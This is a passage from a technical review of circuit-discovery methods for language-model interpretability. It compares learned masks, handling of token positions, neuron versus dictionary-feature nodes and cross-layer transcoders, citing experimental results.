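Learned masks don't always keep these heads. In the name-prediction circuit of Haider and colleagues, the gate for the whole attention block in layer 8 closed, which removed two of the four heads. The circuit still reached an accuracy of 0.958, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a known part of the mechanism is still in the circuit.

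### Masks over SAE features in Gemma 9B

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report on an online forum, applies masks to the features of only four SAEs, about ten layers apart in the residual stream. The mask has a separate gate for each feature at each token position, and a closed gate sets the feature to its average at that position. Training makes the circuit's logit difference match the full model's.

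The circuits have no error nodes. The report argues that error nodes make bad dictionaries look better, because the less an SAE explains, the more information its single error node carries and the fewer features the circuit seems to need.

Learned masks needed fewer features than integrated gradients (IG) for the same faithfulness on every task tested. The gap was small on subject-verb agreement and large on predicting the output of Python code that looks up a name in a dictionary. IG never got much above 50% faithfulness on the Python task. The best circuit in the report reached 95% with fewer than 20 features. Completeness was near zero for both methods and sometimes slightly better for IG.

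The Python circuit relied on features that detect repeated tokens, which led to the prediction that the model would wrongly accept a name that appears in the dictionary as a value but not as a key. On such a prompt, the model gave a probability of 66% to the first digit of a number and only 8% to the start of the correct error message. This is better evidence than a faithfulness score because the failure occurred with nothing ablated.

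The report's readers raised several objections:

- The method selects features but finds no edges. The report's authors agreed and clarified that the arrows in their diagrams showed only the direction of attention.
- Skipping layers can hide the computation. In the extreme case, a single SAE at the last layer could recover the behaviour and explain almost nothing about how the model produced it.
- The penalty shares the Lasso's weakness with related features, and it can miss a whole group of interacting features if each has a weak effect alone.
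- Edge Pruning had already used learned masks for circuits, and the report didn't cite it.
- The code computed running averages incorrectly, which added random error to the values used for ablation. The discussion doesn't settle how much this changed the results.

Another reader noted that in Conmy and colleagues' experiments, an older mask-learning method did only about as well as ACDC. The authors replied that those experiments measured overlap with handmade circuits, while their own measured faithfulness, and that SAE features might also behave differently. They hadn't run the same comparison on neurons, so the report can't distinguish between these explanations.

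### Train one ranking for every circuit size

An ordinary mask gives a circuit of one size, and a different size requires a new training run. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, avoid this by training a single ranking. At each step they draw a random budget $k$ and set the gates to

$$m_i = \sigma(S_i + c_k),$$

where $S_i$ is the trainable score of node $i$ and $c_k$ is a shift that makes the gates add up to $k$. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives gates of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every gate rises with the budget, so the smaller circuits nest inside the larger ones, and the loss needs no sparsity penalty.

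The method is closely related to attribution, because after one step of plain gradient descent its scores equal, on average, a form of integrated gradients. Further training can correct these scores. Arora and colleagues tested the method on components, edges, MLP neurons and SAE features. Training ordinary masks for a full range of sizes took about 50 times as much compute as this method and gave worse results.

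The edge version scored 5.6 on the MIB benchmark's leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. These scores measure the area under a curve, and circuits that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. The circuits therefore favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, which is what their training rewards. The measure also gives most of its weight to large circuits. On a second measure that emphasises small circuits, the method was ahead of IG for some kinds of node and slightly behind for others.

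### Different runs can give different circuits

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained DiscoGP masks on name prediction with an extra penalty for reusing the edges of an earlier circuit. They found two circuits in GPT-2 small, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both gave the right answer on every example. The two shared only 96 edges, about twice as many as chance would give. Even without the penalty, 20 runs from different random starts had only 20 edges in common, out of 6,560 that appeared in at least one run.

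The loss affects how much the circuits vary. When Chen and colleagues trained Edge Pruning to match the full model's output distribution, the two least similar circuits shared 34% of their combined edges. When they trained it only to give the right name, the figure fell to 6.4%. Bhaskar and colleagues, who also matched the full distribution, found overlaps of 50–70% between runs. Haider and colleagues report that their node gates kept nearly the same heads across five runs on Llama 3.2 1B.

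Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the same task. They attribute the greater stability under the KL loss to edges that preserve the rest of the output and have little to do with the task. Alternatively, a loss computed only on the answer may be low even for subgraphs that the intact model doesn't rely on, especially when the missing edges are set to zero. The overlap figures fit both explanations. Either way, an edge that is missing from one learned circuit may still matter. Repeating the training from several random starts shows which edges recur, but each repeat requires a full run.

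## Decide whether token positions stay separate

The scores, cutoffs and masks described so far can treat a unit as one node for the whole prompt or as a separate node at each token position. Separate positions show where in the prompt a mechanism acts, and they tend to give smaller circuits for the same faithfulness. But scores from many prompts can only be averaged position by position if each position plays the same role in every prompt. Merging positions removes that requirement, but effects with opposite signs at different positions may cancel out.

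### What merging does to the scores

Suppose a model reads "The parents near the car", and one edge runs from an early MLP block to a later attention head. At "parents", the edge carries information about a plural noun and adds 0.5 to the lead of "are" over "is". At "car", it carries information about a singular noun and subtracts 0.5. If positions stay separate, both copies of the edge exceed a cutoff of 0.1 in magnitude and are kept. Merging the positions gives the edge a score of $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, so it is pruned.

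The zero is correct for the merged edge. If the two effects are additive, cutting the edge at both positions leaves the metric unchanged, so the circuit can be faithful without it. But a reader of that circuit would not learn that the edge carries the number of both nouns.

Merging also means an edge stays at every position or at none. Suppose another edge scores 0.8 at one position of a 15-token prompt and 0 at the rest. Keeping it adds 14 useless copies to the circuit. An edge that scores 0.06 at each position gets a total of 0.9 and ranks above the first.

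*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) measured both problems on name prediction in GPT-2 small. It ranked edges by the sum of their absolute scores over all positions and compared this with two other rankings. The first sums the signed scores before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative scores can cancel. The second uses only the largest absolute score at any position, so many small effects don't add up to a high rank. The table shows how many of the top edges differ. The controls show how much a ranking changes between subsets of the data when the method stays the same.

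| Edges compared | Differ because of cancellation | Control | Differ because of many small effects | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

Each problem changes about one in six of the top 1% of edges. Summing absolute values would prevent the cancellation but would still favour edges with many small effects.

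### Score edges that cross positions

The usual formula for edge attribution patching (EAP) works only within one position, because a component writes only to the residual stream at its own position. Haklay and colleagues' method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), adds crossing edges. Each one connects an attention head at one position to the same head at a later position. Let $z_t$ be the head's output at position $t$, and $z_t^*$ its output after a change involving an earlier position $t'$. The score is

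$$\hat{I} = (z_t^* - z_t)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_t}.$$

There are three crossing edges for each pair of positions, with a different $z_t^*$ for each:

- **Value:** replace the value vector at $t'$ with its corrupted version and keep the attention weights.
- **Key:** replace the key at $t'$ and recompute the attention weights.
- **Query:** use the corrupted query at $t$ only for its match with the key at $t'$, and recompute the weights.

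Suppose the head at "car" gives "parents" an attention weight of 0.5. If the corrupted value would lower the metric by 1.6 at a weight of 1, the value edge scores $0.5 \times (-1.6) = -0.8$.

PEAP recomputes the softmax exactly for key and query edges, as the query-key fix in AtP\* does. It has the same limitation as that fix, so it could identify a saturated key as important but still miss the component that wrote the information into that key.

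Crossing edges also keep the graph fairly small. Connecting every component directly to every head at later positions gives GPT-2 small about 2.7 million edges on a 15-token prompt. With PEAP, information first enters the head at its own position and then crosses, so many sources share one crossing edge. The total is

$$15 \times 32{,}491 + 3 \times 144 \times 120 = 539{,}205.$$

The same calculation for 12 tokens gives 423,588. The paper prints "423,59.0" for its 12-token prompts, which looks like nearly the same number with a digit missing. The disadvantage of sharing is that if two components write to a head at "parents" and the head sends information to two later positions, the graph can't show which component's information went to which position.

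### Use labelled spans for prompts of different lengths

A prompt about "the war" and one about "the Black Plague" may have the same structure but different numbers of tokens. Haklay and colleagues line them up with a schema, an ordered list of labelled spans that together cover the whole prompt. "War" and "Black Plague" both belong to the span "Subject", and the graph has one position per span.

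1. Score every edge on the real tokens of each prompt.
2. For each pair of spans, add up the scores of all matching edges between their tokens.
3. Average these sums over the prompts and choose a circuit in the span graph.
4. To test the circuit on a prompt, turn each chosen edge back into all the token-level edges it stands for.

Positions are still merged inside a span, so effects can cancel there, and many small effects can add up in a long span. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), a study of how Gemma-2 2B learns from examples in its prompt, makes a similar compromise by letting one position in the circuit hold several tokens. It always keeps the edges within a position that the circuit uses, because it studies how information moves between positions.

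#### How a language model writes the schema

Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the schemas. It proposed one for each of three groups of five prompts, then combined the three into one. It then tried to divide each of the 15 prompts according to the combined schema, making up to three attempts per prompt. If it failed on at least 20% of the prompts, the process started again.

A schema that makes grammatical sense may not match the computation in the model under study. A second version therefore gives Claude the tokens that matter most to that model. It multiplies each token's embedding by the gradient of the metric, takes the length of the result as the token's score, and applies a softmax to the scores across the prompt. It marks tokens with more than an equal share as important, and Claude gives a token its own span if it is important in many prompts.

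The marks changed how Claude divided prompts on the year-range task, where prompts look like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and the corrupted version changes the first year to 1701. Without the marks, Claude put all four digits of the first year into one span. With them, it separated the last two digits, the only part that differs between the inputs, as did a human-written schema.

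### How much smaller the circuits are

The experiments used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to test it. In one prompt from Winobias, one of the three tasks, a doctor offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them", and the model has to identify who "she" refers to. The right answer is "doctor", but Haklay and colleagues kept only prompts on which Llama-3-8B gave the stereotyped answer.

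The table gives the average size of the full graph and the quality of the spans Claude made with the importance marks. A division is valid if it puts every token into exactly one span and keeps the spans in order. Agreement is the share of spans that match a person's division under the same schema.

| Task and model | Edges in the full graph | Valid prompts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year ranges, GPT-2 small | about 424,000 | 100% | 100% |
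| Name prediction, GPT-2 small | 593,000 | 98.7% | 86.8% |
| Name prediction, Llama-3-8B | 25.7 million | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| Winobias, Llama-3-8B | 33.8 million | 96.5% | 98.6% |

These are the best of three runs. Across all runs and tasks, including those without the marks, validity fell as low as 48.1%. The pipeline discards invalid divisions but keeps those that are valid but wrong. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o didn't produce enough valid divisions to be usable.

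Haklay and colleagues measured faithfulness in two ways. "Soft" faithfulness is the circuit's metric divided by the full model's, without subtracting the score of an empty circuit. "Hard" faithfulness is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model predict the same token. They plot both against circuit size but give no table of values. In the plots, circuits that kept positions separate reached high hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes than circuits that merged them, on every task. On year ranges, they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges for similar faithfulness.

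Part of this gain comes from how the edges are counted. An edge in a merged circuit has to stay at all 12 positions of a year-range prompt, so it presumably counts as 12 edges. This is a fair measure of how much of the model remains intact during the test, but a less fair measure of how much a person has to read, because a merged diagram shows the edge once.

Schemas that Claude wrote using the importance marks did about as well as human-written ones. For name prediction in Llama-3-8B, the schemas did not differ significantly across runs, and all did better than merged positions.

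Small Winobias circuits often gave the right answer, although the full model had given the stereotyped answer on every prompt. The stereotyped answer became more common as the circuits grew, and this shift was sharper when token positions were kept separate. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components support both answers. A small circuit may therefore contain the part of the model that solves the task but lack the part that produces the bias under study.

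### Sum over positions when the text has no common structure

Marks and colleagues keep token positions separate for templated prompts and combine them for free text. Their agreement prompts follow templates, such as "The secretaries near the cars", in which the subject is always at the same position. They treat a feature at "secretaries" and the same feature at "cars" as two nodes, and average each node's effect over the prompts. In free text, the tenth token of one passage doesn't correspond to the tenth token of another, so they sum a feature's effects over all positions in a passage and then average over passages. Each feature is then a single node. Because the sums keep their signs, positive and negative effects within a passage can cancel.

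*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) builds a graph that connects parts of the model's weights. Each edge sums signed contributions over all prompts in a training dataset and all valid pairs of positions. Because positive and negative contributions may cancel, the paper also computes a version that ignores signs. Comparing the two versions takes little compute and can help detect cancellation. An edge with a large unsigned total and a signed total near zero probably does different things on different prompts or at different positions.

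#### Merge after the search

An attribution graph for a single prompt doesn't require matching positions across prompts, so the only reason to merge its positions is to make it readable. Mazur and colleagues, who trace features in image generators, merge positions only after they finish searching for sources. If they merged first, the graph would omit any feature whose contributions cancelled across positions, and the search would not reach the upstream features that feed into it.

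The table shows the median size of their graphs before and after merging, before any pruning.

| Target feature | Nodes, separate | Nodes, merged | Edges, separate | Edges, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 10,356 | 900 | 1,442,714 | 272,805 |
| Text | 4,092 | 1,010 | 1,302,581 | 421,750 |

Merging token positions mostly removes error nodes and input nodes, which occur at every position. Features merge only if the search expanded them at several positions.

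Merging leaves the total contribution to the target unchanged, but pruning happens afterwards and uses the merged edges. Pruning can therefore remove a feature that the search kept if the feature's effects cancel. Mazur and colleagues say this didn't seem to be the main limitation in their graphs, but they don't report a measurement.

They also store a map of where each merged feature was active. For the prompt "A red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the maps show that the location features behind a "red" feature fire on "red house on the left". The maps recover where each feature was active, but not whether it helped or hurt at each position.

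### What misaligned positions do to averages

Tokens first need to line up within each pair of prompts. Patching replaces the clean activation at, say, position 5 with the corrupted activation at position 5. An extra token early in the corrupted prompt would shift everything after it, so the patch would swap in activations from the wrong word. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) avoids this by building corrupted prompts with the same number of tokens as the clean ones.

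Averaging also requires alignment between pairs, because keeping misaligned positions separate can remove an edge that merging would have kept. Suppose an edge always scores 0.6 at the subject, and the subject is equally often the second, third, fourth or fifth token. With separate positions, the edge averages 0.15 at each of the four, so a cutoff of 0.2 removes it from all of them. With merged positions, it scores 0.6 and stays in the graph.

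Misalignment can also make an edge's scores cancel again. In half of the standard name-prediction prompts, the name to be predicted comes first ("Mary" in "Mary and John"), and in the other half it comes second. If an edge scores +0.5 at that name and −0.5 at the repeated one, its scores average to zero at both positions. Schemas can't fix this directly because their spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so Haklay and colleagues built a separate graph for each order. Putting both names into a single span would allow one graph, but it would mix their signals.

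The test of a finished circuit also has to treat positions the way the circuit does. Marks and colleagues replace an ablated feature with its average at that position, which is meaningful only if the position has a consistent role. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the handmade name-prediction circuit, which specifies positions. Its faithfulness was consistently lower when they ablated at every position instead of only where the specification called for it. They recommend testing a circuit at specific positions if it was defined that way.

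Even prompts whose token positions align perfectly may not share one mechanism. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from different templates of the same task and found that the circuits differed considerably between templates. It concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. Averaging over templates could therefore produce a circuit that the model doesn't use on any of them.

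Different edges don't always mean different mechanisms, however. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly extracted circuits for a copying task from the same kind of data. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three extractions, yet circuits generally worked about as well on data from another extraction as on their own. The stronger evidence of different mechanisms in *Demystifying Variance* is a patching result in which a circuit chosen on one prompt to encourage plural verbs encouraged singular ones on another. Makou and colleagues merged positions in their graphs and note that their results therefore can't rule out differences at particular positions.

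## Choose between neurons and dictionary features

Most work on fine-grained circuits has assumed that neurons make poor nodes, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In 2024, Marks and colleagues found evidence for this in a small model, where feature circuits were far smaller than neuron circuits. In 2026, Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits about as small as feature circuits in a much larger model. Using features also adds the compute needed to train a dictionary, while neurons are already part of the model.

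### The case for features in Pythia-70M

On subject-verb agreement, Marks and colleagues needed fewer than 100 feature nodes to explain most of the model's behaviour, but about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. They found a similar gap when they tested completeness. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, while getting the same effect with neurons required ablating hundreds.

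They also asked people to rate each unit's interpretability from 0 to 100. The raters saw the texts that activated each unit most strongly and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the unit was ablated.

| Units rated | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Top 30 for agreement across a relative clause | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Top 30 for a profession classifier | 36.0 | 81.5 |

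Raters scored features that mattered for a task higher than random features, but scored neurons about the same whether they mattered for the task or were random. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and they often labelled features by topic and overlooked grammar, so the exact scores might differ with other raters.

Readable units let people find and remove signals that a classifier shouldn't use. Marks and colleagues trained the profession classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They then inspected the 67 features in its circuit and ablated the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and accuracy for gender, which should be at chance, fell from 87.4% to 54.0%.

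They gave up on doing the same with neurons because they could interpret almost none. Instead, they used the balanced set to choose the 55 neurons most responsible for predicting gender. Ablating these neurons raised profession accuracy only to 75.5% and left gender accuracy at 73.2%.

#### What happens without error nodes

Because error nodes contributed to the feature circuits' results, Marks and colleagues also tested the circuits without them. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the maximum faithfulness that a circuit of any size could reach.

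The quality of the dictionaries probably explains the difference. When Marks and colleagues replaced an activation with its reconstruction, the model's loss rose by 0.01–0.05 for attention outputs, 0.06–0.15 for MLP outputs and 0.24–0.58 for the residual stream. These figures are for one dictionary at a time, and errors can compound when dictionaries are used at several layers.

The error nodes keep the node count low, but they can't perform the task alone. Ablating a few features removed the behaviour even with every error node left in place.

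### The case for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues used the same agreement benchmark and built on the same code. For each of the four kinds of sentence, they chose nodes on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the circuit on 40 others. About 200 MLP neurons reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four kinds. In this count, a neuron that matters at two token positions counts twice.

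Two changes account for the result. Measuring neurons before the down projection has the larger effect and explains the hundredfold difference from circuits of MLP output coordinates.

They attribute this to the nonlinearity, which acts on each activation separately and so favors individual neurons as units. The output coordinates are not favored in this way, because someone could rotate the output vector and adjust the later weights to match without changing what the model computes.

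The scores fit this explanation. Neuron scores have a wider spread and more outliers than scores for output coordinates, so the top few neurons account for more of the effect. The best neurons are also spread through the model's depth, while the best output coordinates are mostly in the last two layers.

With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. The second change, scoring with RelP's linearised backward pass, closed that gap. RelP may help mainly when the nodes are fine-grained. On the MIB benchmark, where the nodes are whole components, RelP and plain edge attribution patching both averaged 0.08 (lower is better), although Arora and colleagues call RelP the best method on that benchmark.

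In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than output-coordinate circuits and close in size to the SAE circuits. In the 2B model, dictionaries with 65,000 features per layer gave circuits of about the same size as dictionaries with 16,000.

### How both results can be right

In Marks and colleagues' study, the 1,500 "neurons" in Pythia-70M were coordinates of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. Arora and colleagues also found that output coordinates perform badly compared with SAE features. Marks and colleagues did not test the units that did well in Llama.

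The circuits also leave different amounts of the model running. In Pythia-70M, the nodes cover attention, MLPs and the residual stream, so ablating everything outside the circuit affects all three. A circuit of MLP neurons in Llama has no attention nodes, so the attention heads keep working during the test, and faithfulness measures only what the MLP neurons add. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4, and it is still 1 with every MLP neuron ablated. A circuit with a logit difference of 4 gets a faithfulness of 1, but its neurons account for only 3 of the 4 points. The other point comes from parts of the model that the circuit doesn't describe.

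The models also differ, since Llama has gated MLP blocks and Pythia-70M doesn't. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may let a model store more concepts while keeping its neurons sparse. But the two studies differ in model size, training data and scoring method too, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of gating.

The Llama study provides the fairest evidence because it compares neurons and SAE features using the same model, prompts and ablations. The neurons matched the MLP dictionaries even though the SAE circuits could include error nodes, which should have made those circuits smaller. But the benchmark measures only a circuit's size and effect, not how easily a person can interpret its nodes.

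### What a dictionary costs

Ameisen and colleagues estimate how long it would take to train cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for two Gemma 2 models on one H100 GPU. A CLT with 2 million features would take about 210 hours for the 2B model, and one with 5 million features would take about 3,844 hours for the 9B model. Both estimates assume that training uses half of the GPU's peak speed.

A dictionary is trained only once, so the training time per graph depends on how many graphs people make with it. Over 1,000 graphs, training the smaller CLT adds about 13 minutes of GPU time to each, and training the larger one adds almost four hours. Over 100,000 graphs, these figures fall to 8 seconds and 2.3 minutes. Hanna and Ameisen needed between a few seconds and two minutes to build a graph, so when many people share a dictionary, its training can eventually take less time per graph than the tracing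 does.

Sharing trained CLTs doesn't help someone who wants to follow a model through training, because the features may change between checkpoints. Training a new CLT at each of 100 checkpoints of the 2B model would take 21,000 GPU-hours, while neurons are available at every checkpoint without extra training.

#### Memory

The table gives rough sizes at two bytes per parameter. The SAE sizes come from the dictionary dimensions. The CLT sizes come from estimates of training compute, since training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

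| Dictionary | Features | Parameters | Memory | Size relative to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, all 19 SAEs | 622,592 | 0.64 billion | 1.3 GB | 9 times |
| Gemma-2-2B, residual-stream SAEs | 425,984 | 2.0 billion | 3.9 GB | 0.8 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP-output SAEs | 1,048,576 | 8.6 billion | 17 GB | 1.1 times |
| Gemma-2-2B, CLT | 2 million | 63 billion | 127 GB | 24 times |
| Gemma-2-9B, CLT | 5 million | 383 billion | 767 GB | 41 times |

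CLTs are so large because each feature has a separate output direction for every layer it writes to. Tracing one prompt doesn't require the whole CLT to be in fast memory at once. For the 2B model, the input directions take up about 9 GB and are enough to find the active features. A program can then load only those features' output directions.

#### Reading

Neuron circuits can take less GPU time but more human work to interpret. The agreement circuits had fewer than 100 feature nodes in one study and about 200 neuron nodes in the other, though the comparison is loose because the studies used different models. If a dictionary removed 100 nodes from a circuit, and a researcher needed five minutes to label each one, it would save more than eight hours of reading per circuit.

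That saving requires a graph small enough to read. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got 55 nodes at their default pruning threshold of 0.8 and 236 nodes at 0.95. The smaller graph left more of its nodes' input unexplained. When nodes were weighted by their influence, known features and tokens supplied 70% of the input in the smaller graph and 87% in the larger one.

Dictionaries can also split one concept across several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each "say 'during'" feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger dictionaries made the features narrower. Researchers therefore have to group features by hand, as they do with neurons.

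### Why use cross-layer transcoders?

In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer. A signal of constant size therefore becomes relatively weaker, and the model has to write it again so that later layers can still read it. In a graph with separate units in each layer, each repeated write adds a node. A CLT feature can write to all later layers, so one node can replace the whole series.

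Ameisen and colleagues give the example "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a seven-step chain of features that all meant Copenhagen. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) merged them into features in layer 1. In their example graphs for a capital analogy, the average path from the prompt to the output was 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

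Short paths are less likely to break, because a single missing feature can cut off everything before it. If a dictionary has an independent 90% chance of containing each feature, it contains every feature in a chain of seven only 48% of the time.

In another example, 61% of the influence on the output started at the prompt's tokens in the CLT graph, compared with 37% in the graph built with per-layer transcoders. The rest started at error nodes. For the same training compute, CLTs did as well as per-layer transcoders on some measures and better on others, because they needed fewer features.

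But merging can hide a real mechanism. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then strengthen each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. If the original model works that way, the CLT has simplified the graph by changing the mechanism.

The replacement also doesn't fully reproduce the model's behavior. When the largest CLT replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues corrected the errors for a given prompt and then perturbed the activations, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with those in the original model, and the match got worse in later layers. A neuron graph also uses approximate scores and edges, but its nodes are part of the original model.

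CLTs clearly beat neurons on interpretability and on reproducing the model's output. The neuron baseline in that comparison set every neuron below an activation threshold to zero. Arora and colleagues object that the comparison should instead run the same gradient-based tracing with neurons in place of CLT features. A highly active neuron passes the threshold even if it has little effect on the answer.

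### The Texas circuit

Arora and colleagues tested whether neurons could reveal intermediate steps of reasoning. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to identify the state, Texas, and then its capital, Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had already used CLT features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers this question.

The researchers took the 23 neurons they had picked from the 257 by their automatically written descriptions, and sorted them into six groups:

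- six neurons for capitals
- six for states
- two for Dallas
- two for Texas
- four for saying a capital
- three for saying Austin

These match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model with different units.

The researchers then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top prediction for five of the six groups, all except "state", in ways that fitted their labels. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state.

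Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had a similar effect across a set of 50 questions. Its description referred to the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. Changing its activation could switch the top answer from the capital to the state (for example, from "Austin" to "Texas") on most of the questions.

This is good evidence that some neurons have a readable causal role, but weaker evidence that the whole circuit is readable, because the other 234 neurons don't appear in the diagram. The researchers had also excluded 12 neurons from the start because those neurons were active in every dataset and at many positions.

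Choosing neurons by their descriptions can miss important ones. In a separate experiment on addition, Arora and colleagues found a neuron whose attribution score identified sums ending in 1 with an AUROC of 0.999 (1 is perfect), but whose description was about the word "and" before lists. The researchers found its role because they knew every answer in advance and could sort the prompts by the last digit of the sum, which is rarely possible outside arithmetic.

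Birardi and Paulo ran a similar but larger test on features, with 2,450 pairs of states and random features as a control. Running the same test on groups of neurons would show whether the Texas result holds at that scale.

### Groups of neurons that recur across prompts

A circuit for one hand-picked question doesn't show whether the model reuses the same neurons elsewhere. Li and Subramani found that few neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (November 2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues searched for recurring groups of neurons without choosing the tasks first. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 10 million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text.

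1. For each prompt, they scored every neuron at the last token by its activation times its gradient, and kept the top five in each layer.
2. They connected two neurons if both made the top five on the same prompts much more often than chance would predict.
3. A community-detection algorithm divided this graph into tightly connected groups, at six levels of fineness. They kept groups of up to 128 neurons.
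4. They tested the groups on another 10 million prompts by setting neurons to zero.

A group explains a set of layers on a prompt if it passes three tests. Removing the group must change the output substantially (a KL divergence of at least 0.7). Keeping only the group must leave the output nearly unchanged (a KL divergence of at most 0.2). Removing nearly all the MLP neurons in those layers must also change the output substantially, because otherwise almost any group could pass the second test.

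The search found thousands of groups. Groups explained at least one layer on 10.3% of the test prompts, at least four layers on 8.7%, and at least twelve on 3.3%. In a smaller run with a million discovery prompts, the groups covered 9.9% of prompts, while groups with shuffled members covered 2.9%. Chance therefore accounts for some but far from all of the coverage.

#### Six neurons for "an"

One group of six neurons, spread across six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", whether or not it had passed the tests on them. Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and removing nearly all of the other 86,010 neurons in the same layers gave only 0.053.

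The neurons can substitute for each other. With the rest of those layers removed, the group gave a mean divergence of 0.06 on a sample of 100 prompts. Removing any one neuron left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, while removing all six raised it to 4.56. A test that patches one neuron at a time would therefore find almost no effect. Other groups depend on a single neuron. In a group that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

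Keeping the six neurons also meant keeping four that rank among the most important on a large share of all prompts. Three of these are among the 12 neurons that Arora and colleagues excluded by hand from their Texas circuit. Omitting such neurons makes a diagram easier to read, but the computation may still depend on them.

#### What the groups do

A language model classified 5,281 of the groups, so the labels are rough. Common phrases such as "each other" made up 42% of the groups, and another 20% suppressed a particular token. Grammar accounted for only 2.9% of groups but 15.3% of the prompts that the classified groups explained. Retrieval and computation, which includes factual recall and arithmetic, accounted for 2.9% of those prompts. Subject-verb agreement, the benchmark used for the 200-neuron result, may therefore be an unusually good case for neurons.

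The study is also relevant to the neuron baseline of Ameisen and colleagues. When Shilov and colleagues ranked neurons by activation alone, the groups covered only 2.5–2.7% of prompts, slightly fewer than the shuffled groups did. When they ranked neurons by activation times gradient, the groups covered 9.9%. This supports the objection that a baseline chosen by activation makes neurons look worse than they are.

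The true figure could be higher than 10.3%, because the search could easily miss groups. It looked only at the last token, so it couldn't find a group that reads the subject's number at "parents" and uses it at "car". It also left out the last two layers and assigned each neuron to only one group at each level of fineness. On the other hand, "explained" means only that a group accounts for what the MLP neurons in certain layers contribute while attention and all the other layers are still running.

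### What would settle the choice

The most useful missing experiment, which Arora and colleagues ask for, would build attribution graphs of the same prompts in the same model, once with CLT features and once with neurons chosen by gradient. If the neuron graphs were about as small and predicted the effects of interventions as well, the compute a CLT requires would be hard to justify for most work. If the neuron graphs needed many more nodes because the same information recurs in every layer, the result would favour CLTs.

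Readability needs a similar test, in which people rate every unit in matched circuits without knowing which are neurons. The ratings from Pythia-70M don't apply to MLP neurons in Llama, and researchers selected the labelled neurons in the Texas circuit for their meaningful descriptions. A large readability advantage for features would matter even if both circuits had 200 nodes.

Neurons may be the better choice for unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues traced a malware request disguised with scrambled capitals and misspellings. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused. A neuron graph has no error nodes and would at least contain the units involved, but it's unclear whether anyone could interpret them.

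For now, starting with neurons takes less compute for a new model, a series of checkpoints or a grammatical task. Features make more sense when a good dictionary already exists and people have to read and edit the circuit, as with the profession classifier. It is still unclear how well either works for factual recall and longer reasoning, because most of the evidence comes from selected examples.

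## Check which mechanisms the cuts removed

A pruned circuit can be small and faithful and still lack part of the mechanism. Faithfulness measures what the surviving nodes can do without the others, so it gives little information about what the deleted nodes were doing. Five tests help to fill the gap:

1. Sweep the threshold and plot the circuit's size against its faithfulness.
2. Ablate the circuit and see whether the rest of the model still does the task.
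3. Patch a sample of the discarded nodes.
4. Score the graph again with a different method and compare the two circuits.
5. Perturb a node that survived and compare the result with the graph's prediction.

The first two need one forward pass per prompt for each circuit, whatever the granularity. The third needs one pass per node or group of nodes in the sample.

### Sweep the threshold

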